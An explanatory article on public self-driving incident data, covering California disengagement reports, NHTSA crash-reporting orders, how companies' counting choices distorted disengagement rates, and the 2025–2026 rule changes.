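# What a decade of public self-driving incident data teaches about learning safely from deployment

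## Self-driving tests on public roads and the records they produce

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Companies have tested such cars on California's public roads under state rules since 2014, and a few now run them with no human driver in the vehicle. Regulators require these companies to report certain crashes. Until April 2026 California also made them report how often a person in a test car had to take over.

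The reports partly show the public how developers improve a machine by operating it among people, and what regulators do when that goes wrong. Developers of general-purpose robots, which are meant for many tasks in unstructured places such as homes and warehouses, will also have to learn from use, so the strengths and faults of the self-driving records matter to them.

### Who is driving

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, uses these levels to decide which crashes companies must report. Its current crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), mainly distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 and above. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must supervise throughout. Systems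 at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, no one has to be ready as long as the vehicle stays within its limits, and a Level 5 system would have no limits. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates Level 4 robotaxis.

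For reporting purposes, NHTSA counts a system as an ADS even with a safety operator in the vehicle, and it counts a prototype if the finished system is meant to be an ADS. A company therefore cannot reclassify an ADS as driver assistance by putting an employee behind the wheel.

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions for which the developer built it. A domain might include the streets of one city in dry weather but exclude freeways and snow. Self-driving companies usually expand by widening this domain or by putting more cars inside it.

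During testing, a trained test driver often sits in the car, watches the ADS and can take over. California's 2018 rules required test drivers to have at least three years of driving experience, a nearly clean licence and no drunk driving in the previous ten years. Once the company removes the test driver, the car is in driverless operation, with or without passengers. People may still help it remotely. A remote assistant advises the vehicle, for example on how to get round an obstacle, while the ADS goes on driving. A remote driver controls the vehicle directly. The state's newest rules, announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), set qualifications and training for both jobs.

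### Why companies learn on the road

On public roads, self-driving cars meet situations that developers rarely encounter in simulation or on closed tracks, because nobody thought to include them. In December 2025, for example, a large power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Waymo has since updated its software to cope better with signals in a blackout, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

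The same paper describes an October 2021 crash in which a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. NHTSA traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which could cause one diagnostic check to indicate wrongly that the car had lost track of its position. The failure required a rare combination of errors. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix as sufficient for the three affected cars.

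In both cases, the company's engineers learned from the event by studying it, and then changed the software. A bad scare improves only the human driver who has it, whereas a software update can improve a whole fleet. A faulty update can spread a mistake just as widely.

As companies change their software, older records also become less relevant to the cars now on the road. A crash from 2023 may have involved software that no car still uses, and a company's total mileage combines the miles driven by many versions. NHTSA asks which version was running, but this is one of three items on its form that a company may ask the agency to keep confidential. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether two crashes involved the same software.

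### How the reporting rules came about

In 2012, California's legislature passed SB 1298, which allowed testing of self-driving cars with a driver on public roads under certain conditions. The DMV's detailed rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to the history note in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48*. In April 2018, the DMV added rules for testing and deployment without a driver. "Deployment" means operation beyond testing, and companies needed a deployment permit before they could charge passengers.

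Federal reporting requirements followed in 2021. Before then, NHTSA received few timely crash notices, and manufacturers differed widely in what they sent. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued on June 29, required named companies to submit crash reports for Level 2 systems as well as ADSs. The agency has amended the Standing General Order (SGO) three times. The current version, issued in April 2025, took effect that June and requires reporting until April 2028.

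On April 28, 2026, California replaced much of its own reporting system. It no longer requires companies to report test-driver takeovers. Instead, they must report certain system failures, hard braking during testing, and immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. They must also report miles travelled under every kind of permit. Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports began on August 26 and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Collision reports now follow the federal format, which California will keep requiring even if the federal government drops its own order.

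The table sets out the four public records that researchers have mostly had to work with.

| Record | Who files | What triggers a report | Mileage included? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Holders of testing permits, once a year | A switch out of autonomous mode because the system failed or because safety required the test driver to take over | Yes, for test driving | 2014 to April 2026 |
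| California collision reports (Form OL 316) | Holders of testing permits; since April 2026, holders of deployment permits too | Under Form OL 316, a collision on a public road with any property damage, injury or death | No | Since 2014; in the federal format since April 2026 |
| Federal SGO | Manufacturers, developers and operators that NHTSA names | A crash on a public road with the ADS or Level 2 system in use at some point in the 30 seconds before it or during it, if the crash meets set thresholds | No | Since 2021 |
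| Mileage published by choice | For driverless miles, only Waymo, according to IIHS | Nothing; the company decides | Yes | Since 2023, with a regular data page since 2024 |

California's old collision rule and its disengagement reports covered only companies operating under a testing permit. The collision rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, applied to any collision in which a test vehicle was "in any manner involved", even if another driver had hit it from behind. The disengagement reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Because of the permit limit, a company that moved from testing to a commercial service stopped filing disengagement reports for that service just as the public began to ride in its cars.

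### Three uses of the same reports

Officials and researchers use incident data to find defects, to decide whether a company may expand, and to compare the safety of self-driving cars with that of human drivers. A record designed for one of these purposes may be poorly suited to another.

One good report can be enough to find a defect. A single collision revealed the Pony.ai fault, and nobody needed to know how many miles the company had driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the order was written for finding defects. The agency wants reports early, so companies must file even when they have not verified the facts, and first reports may be incomplete. This is sensible for early warning, but it makes the reports harder to use as a dataset.

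Regulators deciding whether a company may expand need more than crash reports, because much of what worries a city involves no collision. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered work zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. A car that drives into a work zone and hits nothing triggers neither a federal nor a California crash report. Crash reports also missed driverless cars stuck in traffic. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV knew of these cars only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly paper.

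Comparing safety requires a crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by exposure (the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, usually measured in miles). NHTSA does not ask companies how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it warns that a company with more crashes than another may have driven much further. The word "crash" also has to mean the same thing for human drivers and self-driving systems, and for years it did not. IIHS gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. Until the 2025 amendment, a self-driving company had to log that as a crash, but few human drivers would report it to anyone. Researchers still use the federal data for comparison because there is no other national source.

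The disengagement reports did include miles driven, so anyone could divide takeovers by distance and rank the companies, although the California DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for that.

The incentives also conflict, because a regulator looking for defects wants companies to report generously, while a company whose next permit depends on the same reports has a reason to send as little as the rules allow. Penalties discourage underreporting, since NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day. IIHS judges that self-driving companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report the crashes they should, because breaking the rules would put their business at risk. That is more reassuring about crashes that clearly qualify than about borderline events, where the company itself first judges whether the rules require a report.

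### How much driving the records now cover

Driverless mileage has grown very quickly, and most of the published total comes from Waymo. In February 2023 Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with no human driver. It opened a data page in September 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024), and by the end of June 2026 the total there was 271.3 million miles, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. In late October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's total above 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a short Chinese news item. That figure may include miles with a test driver aboard.

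Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those miles still put pedestrians and other drivers at risk, but no passenger can be hurt, so the share of empty miles can affect an injury rate.

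Permit holders drove only a little over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 30, 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. The California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that have received a permit for driverless testing. Even Waymo's mileage is small compared with ordinary traffic. In the 2021 to 2024 data that IIHS studied, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places, roughly 4,400 for each Waymo mile.

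According to the Assembly paper, self-driving companies sent NHTSA 927 crash reports in the twelve months before June 2026. Since 2021 the companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Of all the crashes reported in those five years, 1,352 were in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. The California DMV had received only 915 collision reports by January 9, 2026, after more than eleven years of collecting them. The federal count for California is higher partly because it ends later. It is probably also higher because the state rule did not apply to companies once they operated under a deployment permit. Duplicates in the federal files may add to the gap, since two companies may report the same crash.

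## Disengagement reports: counting the times a test driver takes over

Journalists used California's disengagement reports to rank the companies, although the state's rule left each company a good deal of freedom over what to count. After the 2018 reports came out, Government Fleet's *Waymo Ranks Lowest Among Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements* put Waymo first, with 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Apple last, with 871.65. The two companies had counted different things, so the nearly 10,000-fold gap between their rates doesn't show how much more often Apple's cars needed a human.

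### What counted as a disengagement

Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a switch out of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if it followed a detected failure of the self-driving technology, or if safety required the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control". A takeover at the end of a shift, for example, did not count.

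Deciding what counts as a "failure", or when safety "requires" a takeover, takes judgment. An ADS that loses track of a cyclist has plainly failed, but if it waits so long at a junction that the driver loses patience, the company could classify the takeover either way. A driver who takes over early rarely learns whether safety required it, because the takeover prevents whatever would have followed. California left the decision to the company, whose own record was at stake.

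The California DMV later described its own rule more broadly than the text supports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the department wrote that companies had needed to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo wrote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that California's term referred only to "certain safety-relevant disengagements". If the regulator and the company with the most miles could read the rule so differently, other companies probably differed in how they read it too. The Robot Report's coverage of the 2018 reports from 48 companies included a complaint that the vague definition had let companies avoid reporting certain events.

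### From the steering wheel to the annual report

Suppose a test car is approaching a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. The driver expects the car to slow, sees that it hasn't, and takes the wheel. That decision takes a second or two and depends on the driver's attention, the company's instructions and how far the driver trusts the software. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes fail to when they should. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats these mistakes as noise in the disengagement data.

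After a takeover, engineers review the recording and may rerun the scene in simulation to see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. If the simulated car slows in time, the company can argue that safety did not require the takeover and leave it out of the report. Companies seem to have done this. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed that companies report takeovers "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likelihood of crashes". The department explained that this would add events in which the manufacturer later decided, based on simulation, that the disengagement had been unnecessary. It named no company and gave no count, so the scale of the screening is unknown.

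If the company judged the takeover reportable, it entered the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, who or what had initiated the takeover, and a plain-language account of the cause. The form, California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), also had columns for each car's yearly disengagements and monthly miles, and companies could attach more detail on causes. The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, reports were due on January 1, and the DMV published them some weeks later. A takeover in early December 2024 therefore reached the public on February 20, 2026, more than 14 months later, and by then the company might have replaced the software several times.

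Companies reported the type of road for each takeover but not how many miles they drove on each type, so readers couldn't calculate a company's takeover rate on city streets, for example. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argued that reports without places and times often make it impossible to compare the safety of different systems. It proposed maps of interventions instead and tried them on four months of data from test cars at the University of California, San Diego.

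### How the rate could improve while the cars did not

Apple's first report shows how a disengagement rate can change because a company changes what it counts. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* describes the letter in which Apple explained the change. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple counted 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July 2018, it reported only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation, and counted 28 in 56,135 miles, or one in about 2,005 miles. The average distance between reported events grew more than 6,000-fold within a single report. The cars may have improved too, but they could not plausibly have improved that much in a few months.

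Apple made the change openly, saying its earlier count was over-inclusive, which was probably true under the wording of the rule. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) pointed out that each company chose what to report, and that Apple would rank much better if the others used similar thresholds. The 871.65 figure in the press rankings averaged Apple's two ways of counting. Using only the new count, Waymo's lead shrinks from nearly 10,000-fold to between five- and sixfold.

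Apple's later figures are just as hard to interpret. Its cars went 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 and 145 in 2020, and Fortune (2021) took the rise as a sign of better technology. Yet the 2019 result was about 17 times worse than the one for late 2018. The totals do not show whether Apple had again changed how it counted disengagements, tested harder manoeuvres or had a bad year.

A company can also lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of controlled-access highways, which are likely to produce fewer disengagements than crowded city streets. Companies did drive in different places. Waymo reported that it drove the vast majority of its 635,868 California miles in the year to November 2016 on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Readers of the reports can't tell whether a company chose easy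 roads to lower its rate or simply started with them.

A company's disengagement rate also depends on when it tells drivers to take over. Apple told its drivers to do so whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as an approaching emergency vehicle or a construction zone, and at any other time they thought it necessary. This policy makes testing safer but worsens the rate. Another company could improve its rate just by telling drivers to wait a little longer. The reporting form had no place for these instructions, so outsiders could suspect this practice but not confirm it from the reports.

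Companies did much of their testing outside California, and California's reports did not cover those miles. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers around Phoenix in 2019, according to Schwall and colleagues, nearly five times the 1.26 million miles they had driven in California in 2018. A company could therefore test immature software in another state and bring only the polished version to California. Waymo's mileage shows how much testing the reports could miss, but it is not evidence that Waymo or any other company moved tests to protect its disengagement rate.

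The reports also excluded driving below Level 3, which gave companies a reason to describe a system as driver assistance. A company that did so would not have to report disengagements or miles to the state, even if its engineers were working towards full automation. The 2026 rules make this harder by allowing the California DMV to consider the company's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

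When a company moved a service to a deployment permit, the disengagement reports for that service ended. The rate for the company's remaining test cars could then rise or fall, depending on whether the miles no longer counted had been hard or easy, even if no car drove differently. California Legislature's *AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required disengagement reports for deployed cars too, starting in July 2025, but the California DMV confirmed in February 2026 that those cars were still exempt.

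### The incentive to leave the wheel alone

In its report for 2015, Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, stressed that it was trying to learn as much as possible about its software rather than minimize disengagements, according to Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times*. A year later, Waymo called disengagements "a natural part of the testing process". By February 2019 the company's tone had changed. Waymo (2019) announced a 50% reduction in its disengagement rate and wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". A test driver who read that would have known that the company wanted fewer disengagements.

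This kind of pressure is dangerous because test drivers are there to prevent crashes. A driver who holds back from taking over improves the rate if the software copes. But if the software fails and the driver doesn't step in, someone may die, as in Uber's fatal crash of 2018. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* concluded that using disengagements per mile as a safety indicator is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to improve the rate rather than safety.

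An invented example shows how far the rate can mislead. Two fleets each drive 100,000 miles on similar roads.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Takeovers | 100 | 20 |
| Miles per takeover | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 2 | 8 |
| Miles per prevented crash | 50,000 | 12,500 |

Fleet B's drivers prevented eight crashes and Fleet A's only two, yet Fleet B looks five times better by miles per takeover. This could happen if Fleet A's drivers take over at every construction zone, as Apple's did, while Fleet B's wait until they are sure of trouble.

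If D is the number of disengagements per mile and p is the share of them that would have ended in a crash, the rate of prevented crashes is D × p. For Fleet A this is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 per 100,000 miles. For Fleet B it is 0.0002 × 0.4, or 8 per 100,000 miles. To estimate how often the cars would have crashed without test drivers, an analyst must also add the crashes that the drivers failed to prevent. California's reports gave D but not p.

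Some writers assume a value for p. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from a Waymo rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles, cites industry estimates that 2% to 8% of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision, and arrives at one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles. The result depends heavily on the assumed share, and the shares companies have found by simulation vary far more than 2% to 8%.

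### Simulating the drive without the takeover

Engineers can estimate p with counterfactual simulation, in which they reconstruct the scene up to the takeover and let a simulated car continue without the driver. Google did this for its 2015 report and found that 13 of 69 safety-related takeovers would otherwise have ended in contact with something, according to Electrek. That makes p about 19%. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones, and the car would have been at fault in ten. Some of the other takeovers still involved potentially harmful errors, including problems with reading traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, and obeying traffic law, according to Google's account as reported by Consumer Watchdog.

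Waymo's 2020 study used the method on a much larger scale, though it is now dated because it describes the software of 2019. Schwall and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, covered the 6.1 million Phoenix miles with test drivers, plus 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. They listed every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. They also included every contact that their simulations predicted would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

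For each takeover, the researchers gave the software the car's position, speed, acceleration and sensor recordings from just before the driver stepped in, and let it drive on for a few simulated seconds. They used the software version the car was running at the time, because later versions had already been improved using these same events. They compared the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlapped, there was no contact.

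An overlap did not prove that a crash would have happened, because the other people on the road had been reacting to the test driver's actions. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the test driver sees that the pedestrian will not cross, overrides the software and keeps going. The car behind never brakes in the recording, so in a simple replay it runs into the slowing Waymo car, although a real driver would probably have slowed too. In such cases the researchers replaced the recorded behaviour with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision, calibrated with data on real crashes and near-crashes. If the vehicles still touched, the researchers graded the likely severity by what the car had hit, how fast and at what angle.

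Schwall and colleagues found 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, and expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In simulation, fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to contact, compared with 19% in Google's earlier figures. Better software may explain some of the difference, but much more of it comes from how disengagements were counted. Google's 69 events were takeovers for safety, whereas Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of autonomous mode.

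The percentage also gives a rough idea of how many disengagements California's definition left out. If 29 contacts were fewer than one in 1,000 disengagements, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles or so. Waymo's California rate for 2018 was one per 11,017 miles. The places and years differ, but the definition probably accounts for most of the gap.

The real and simulated contacts also differed in kind. In 14 of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a test driver can do little to prevent. Only two of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 were angled collisions, such as when one car turned across another's path. Eight of the 47 events were serious enough to set off an airbag, and all eight involved an error or traffic violation by another road user. Five of those eight occurred only in simulation,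 so an analyst who looked only at real collisions would have missed them.

The researchers called such simulations "informative, but not definitive". For simplicity, their models gave each person one fixed response. Real drivers differ in how fast they react, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a crash. The models are also Waymo's property, so outsiders cannot easily check them. And if a test driver overlooks a danger and luck prevents the crash, engineers have no takeover to simulate.

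Using simulation to decide which takeovers to report carries a further risk. Schwall and colleagues added simulated contacts to the public record, whereas a company that screens its takeovers removes events from it. If the company's model underestimates the danger, readers never learn that those events took place.

### What researchers learned from the reports

The reports gave outsiders an early view of why the systems failed. One study reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traced the failures mainly to perception, localization (working out where the car is), mapping, planning and control. Another, of reports from 2017 to 2021, also cited human error, surrounding vehicles and the roadway. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists work that linked disengagements to crashes and looked for factors that make a disengagement without a crash more likely.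 Such findings are hard to combine. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that the DMV set no categories of cause, so researchers sorted the companies' descriptions in different ways.

The reports also distinguished takeovers by the driver from disengagements by the software. Earlier studies found that software disengagements fell as companies gained experience, while driver takeovers stayed frequent. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* attributes this to people's lack of trust in the technology. Apple's letter suggests another explanation, which is that company policy may require drivers to take over even when they trust the car. A 2016 study found that months with many software disengagements also had many driver takeovers, and also treated this as evidence about trust. But months with more driving would have more of both anyway.

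From 2015 to 2017, companies also reported how long the test driver needed to take control after an alert from the car. These times were useful public evidence about how well people supervise automation. By 2024 the rule no longer required companies to report them.

Trends within one company are easier to interpret than comparisons between companies, because fewer things change at once. Google's cars went 785 miles between disengagements for technology failures in the last quarter of 2014, and 5,318 miles a year later. But its record on takeovers for safety reasons stopped improving in the second half of 2015, according to Electrek, so either figure alone would have been misleading. Waymo's overall figure later rose from 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 29,945 in 2020. But it drove only about half as many miles in California in 2020 as in 2018, and the type of testing may also have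 changed.

Human supervision also changes over time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues that a safety case based on disengagements would have to examine the driving software, the drivers' skill at supervising it and the car's own safety systems together. If the software improves while the drivers grow less watchful, both changes reduce the number of takeovers, even though the second makes testing less safe.

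Statisticians could do more with the reports than journalists did, because companies listed monthly miles for each car. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) studied repeated disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. It put both Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, at about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The lowest rate of any company in 2019 was 76 per million miles (0.076 per 1,000), according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. The same work warns that the reports leave out too much for a regulator to use such figures to set a maximum disengagement rate in proportion to the human crash rate. For example, they omit whether a car was carrying finished software or a newly developed component.

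### Why the reports made a poor comparison

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) generalize these objections in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. They argue that data suited to monitoring companies can still be unsuitable for ranking them, because what the regulator measured must match what the ranking is meant to show. They describe four ways in which the two can fail to match.

Construct mismatch occurs when people treat an event, such as a takeover, as if it were the ability they care about, such as driving safely. One fleet can have fewer takeovers than another and still be more dangerous. Exposure mismatch concerns the number of opportunities for an event to happen. The disengagement reports included miles, but a mile of empty road offers fewer chances to go wrong than a mile of city traffic. Domain mismatch occurs when a claim extends beyond the conditions in which the cars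 drove. For instance, a regulator cannot tell from results in suburban Mountain View how the same cars would manage in central San Francisco.

The last of the four, capture and governance mismatch, concerns who defines, records and controls the evidence. Developers hold the fullest data on their own systems but also have a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues want to keep developers involved, because a meaningful evaluation often needs their data, but they also want companies to disclose how they define and collect it, and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible. Judging from Apple's report, this mismatch can outweigh the other three, since a new definition alone could change a rate by a factor of thousands.

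They propose an "evaluation contract", in which an evaluator writes down the claim and then specifies which outcome, exposure, driving conditions, data collection and comparison group could support it. This is sensible and would have stopped most of the press rankings, but it is untested. Their position paper offers no new safety estimates and leaves open how a regulator would put such a contract into practice. Several of the objections were familiar by 2020, and the DMV itself warned against comparing companies. The warnings have had limited effect. In June 2026, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* still described the disengagement data as "one of the most reliable publicly available long-term sources" on the systems' reliability.

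### Why California dropped the reports

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed keeping disengagement reports but having companies file them monthly instead of yearly and sort disengagements into standard categories. Companies would have had to report every takeover that a test driver thought appropriate, regardless of what a later simulation showed. The only exceptions were expected disengagements, either in a planned test or where the car reached the geographic edge of its operational design domain. The department said it used the reports to start conversations with companies about problems and fixes. Its proposal would have shortened the reporting delay, made causes easier to compare and stopped companies from using simulation to decide which takeovers to report, but it would not have made one company's miles comparable with another's.

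The industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports, according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied a revised draft in December 2025. Companies argued that takeovers had little connection with safety, which they could now measure more directly, such as by comparison with human drivers. The DMV agreed and removed the reporting requirement altogether.

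In its final explanation, the California DMV wrote that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of an ADS's safety performance. It agreed with companies that test drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons, which do not necessarily indicate a system failure. That is a good reason not to rank companies by takeovers, but a weaker reason to stop collecting the reports, because only months earlier the department had valued them as a way to find problems. Since the rules changed in April 2026, companies have had to report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the ADS from driving reliably. A company may not have to report a takeover if the ADS misjudged what another driver would do but had no malfunction.

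## Which crashes must be reported

Regulators have to decide how much damage makes a crash reportable, how recently the ADS must have been driving and how soon the report is due. Crashes still seem easier to count than takeovers, because damage exists whether or not the company thinks it matters. California and NHTSA set these requirements differently, and NHTSA has since made two substantive changes to its own.

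### California's Form OL 316

A company testing in California had ten days to send the DMV a Form OL 316 after any collision, however minor the damage. Under the California Code of Regulations, the company also had to explain in full how the collision happened and name everyone involved, with their addresses if it had them.

The wording covered crashes even when the ADS was not driving. If a test driver steering by hand clipped a parked car's mirror, the company had to file the same form as if the software had been driving. Anyone who counts the forms to judge the software therefore has to check each one to see whether the software was driving.

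### From a crash to a federal record

The federal SGO covers far more vehicles, including millions of privately owned cars with Level 2 driver assistance, and it has more conditions. One is that the company must know about the crash, which NHTSA calls having "notice". Notice can come from the car's data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has notice, not the day of the crash.

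The event must also count as a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has defined a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle can be involved without touching anything. When a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi counts as involved if its braking contributed to the crash, or if someone alleges that it did.

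Finally, the ADS or Level 2 system must have been on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting scheme, the window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is wrong about whether the system is driving. Without a window, companies would not have to report a crash if the system shut down a second before impact. But a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window also brings in crashes unrelated to the system. If a test driver took over, drove normally for 20 seconds and then hit a post, the company would still have to report the crash.

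California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* now requires companies applying for a deployment permit to certify that their cars store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and to keep the data for three years. This provides some of the evidence needed to check what happened in those 30 seconds, but the requirement applies to collisions in autonomous mode, so it may not help with a crash just after a takeover.

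Companies file their reports through a web portal. NHTSA publishes them monthly, after removing the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

### How the order changed

In the original order of June 2021, NHTSA gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day. A crash was serious if it killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag, left a vehicle needing a tow or involved a "vulnerable road user". That term covers anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. These rules applied to both ADSs and Level 2 systems. For an ADS, companies also had to report every other crash, however minor, by the 15th of the following month. A company with nothing to report had to confirm that each month.

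NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed only the website and form that companies used to report crashes. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect on May 15, gave companies five days instead of one to report a crash that was serious only because a vehicle was towed or an air bag deployed. NHTSA also specified that a system counts as engaged if someone tried to switch it on during the 30-second window, even if the attempt failed. This covers a driver who presses the button and relaxes without noticing that the system hasn't turned on.

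Since NHTSA's third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, companies have had five days to report any serious crash. They no longer have to update every such report on the tenth day or confirm each month that they had nothing to report. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is now usually enough. Companies must update a report of a serious crash only when they learn something materially new about one of nine items, such as the severity of injuries or whether the system was on. They no longer have to update monthly reports.

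NHTSA also narrowed the range of crashes that companies must report, as the table shows.

| Type of crash | June 2021 order | May 2023 version | June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day, even if no vehicle hit the person | 1 day, even if no vehicle hit the person | 5 days, but only if a vehicle hit the person |
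| Air bag inflates | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle needs a tow, ADS | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle needs a tow, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Any other crash, ADS | 15th of next month | 15th of next month | 15th of next month, if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if there is any property damage and the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |
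| Any other crash, Level 2 | No report | No report | No report |

If a crash fits more than one row, the shortest deadline applies.

### Three invented crashes

In the first example, a driver rolls into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and scrapes its bumper. Nobody is hurt, and the repair will cost $400. In the second, a turning robotaxi hits a cyclist and bends the bicycle's wheel, but the cyclist is unhurt. In the third, a car with its Level 2 system on slides into a guardrail. The air bags don't deploy and nobody goes to hospital, but the car has to be towed.

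| Crash | Under the 2021 order | Under the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped robotaxi bumper, $400 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Cyclist hit by a robotaxi, unhurt, bent wheel | Report within 1 day, update on the 10th day | Report within 5 days |
| Level 2 car towed from a guardrail | Report within 1 day, update on the 10th day | No report |

The scraped bumper no longer has to be reported because the other car hit the robotaxi. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's summary of the changes, uses a similar light knock as its example of a newly exempt crash. If the robotaxi had rolled into the other car, its operator would still have to report the crash, even for $400 of damage. Under the order's wording, the parking-lot scrape that IIHS gives as an example of a trivial crash must also still be reported if it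 causes any damage, because no other vehicle was involved.

The $1,000 limit exempts fewer crashes than it might seem to. Auto Innovators (2026), a trade group for carmakers, suppliers and self-driving developers, pointed out in its comments on the renewal that even a small knock to a car fitted with ADS sensors could easily cost more than $1,000.

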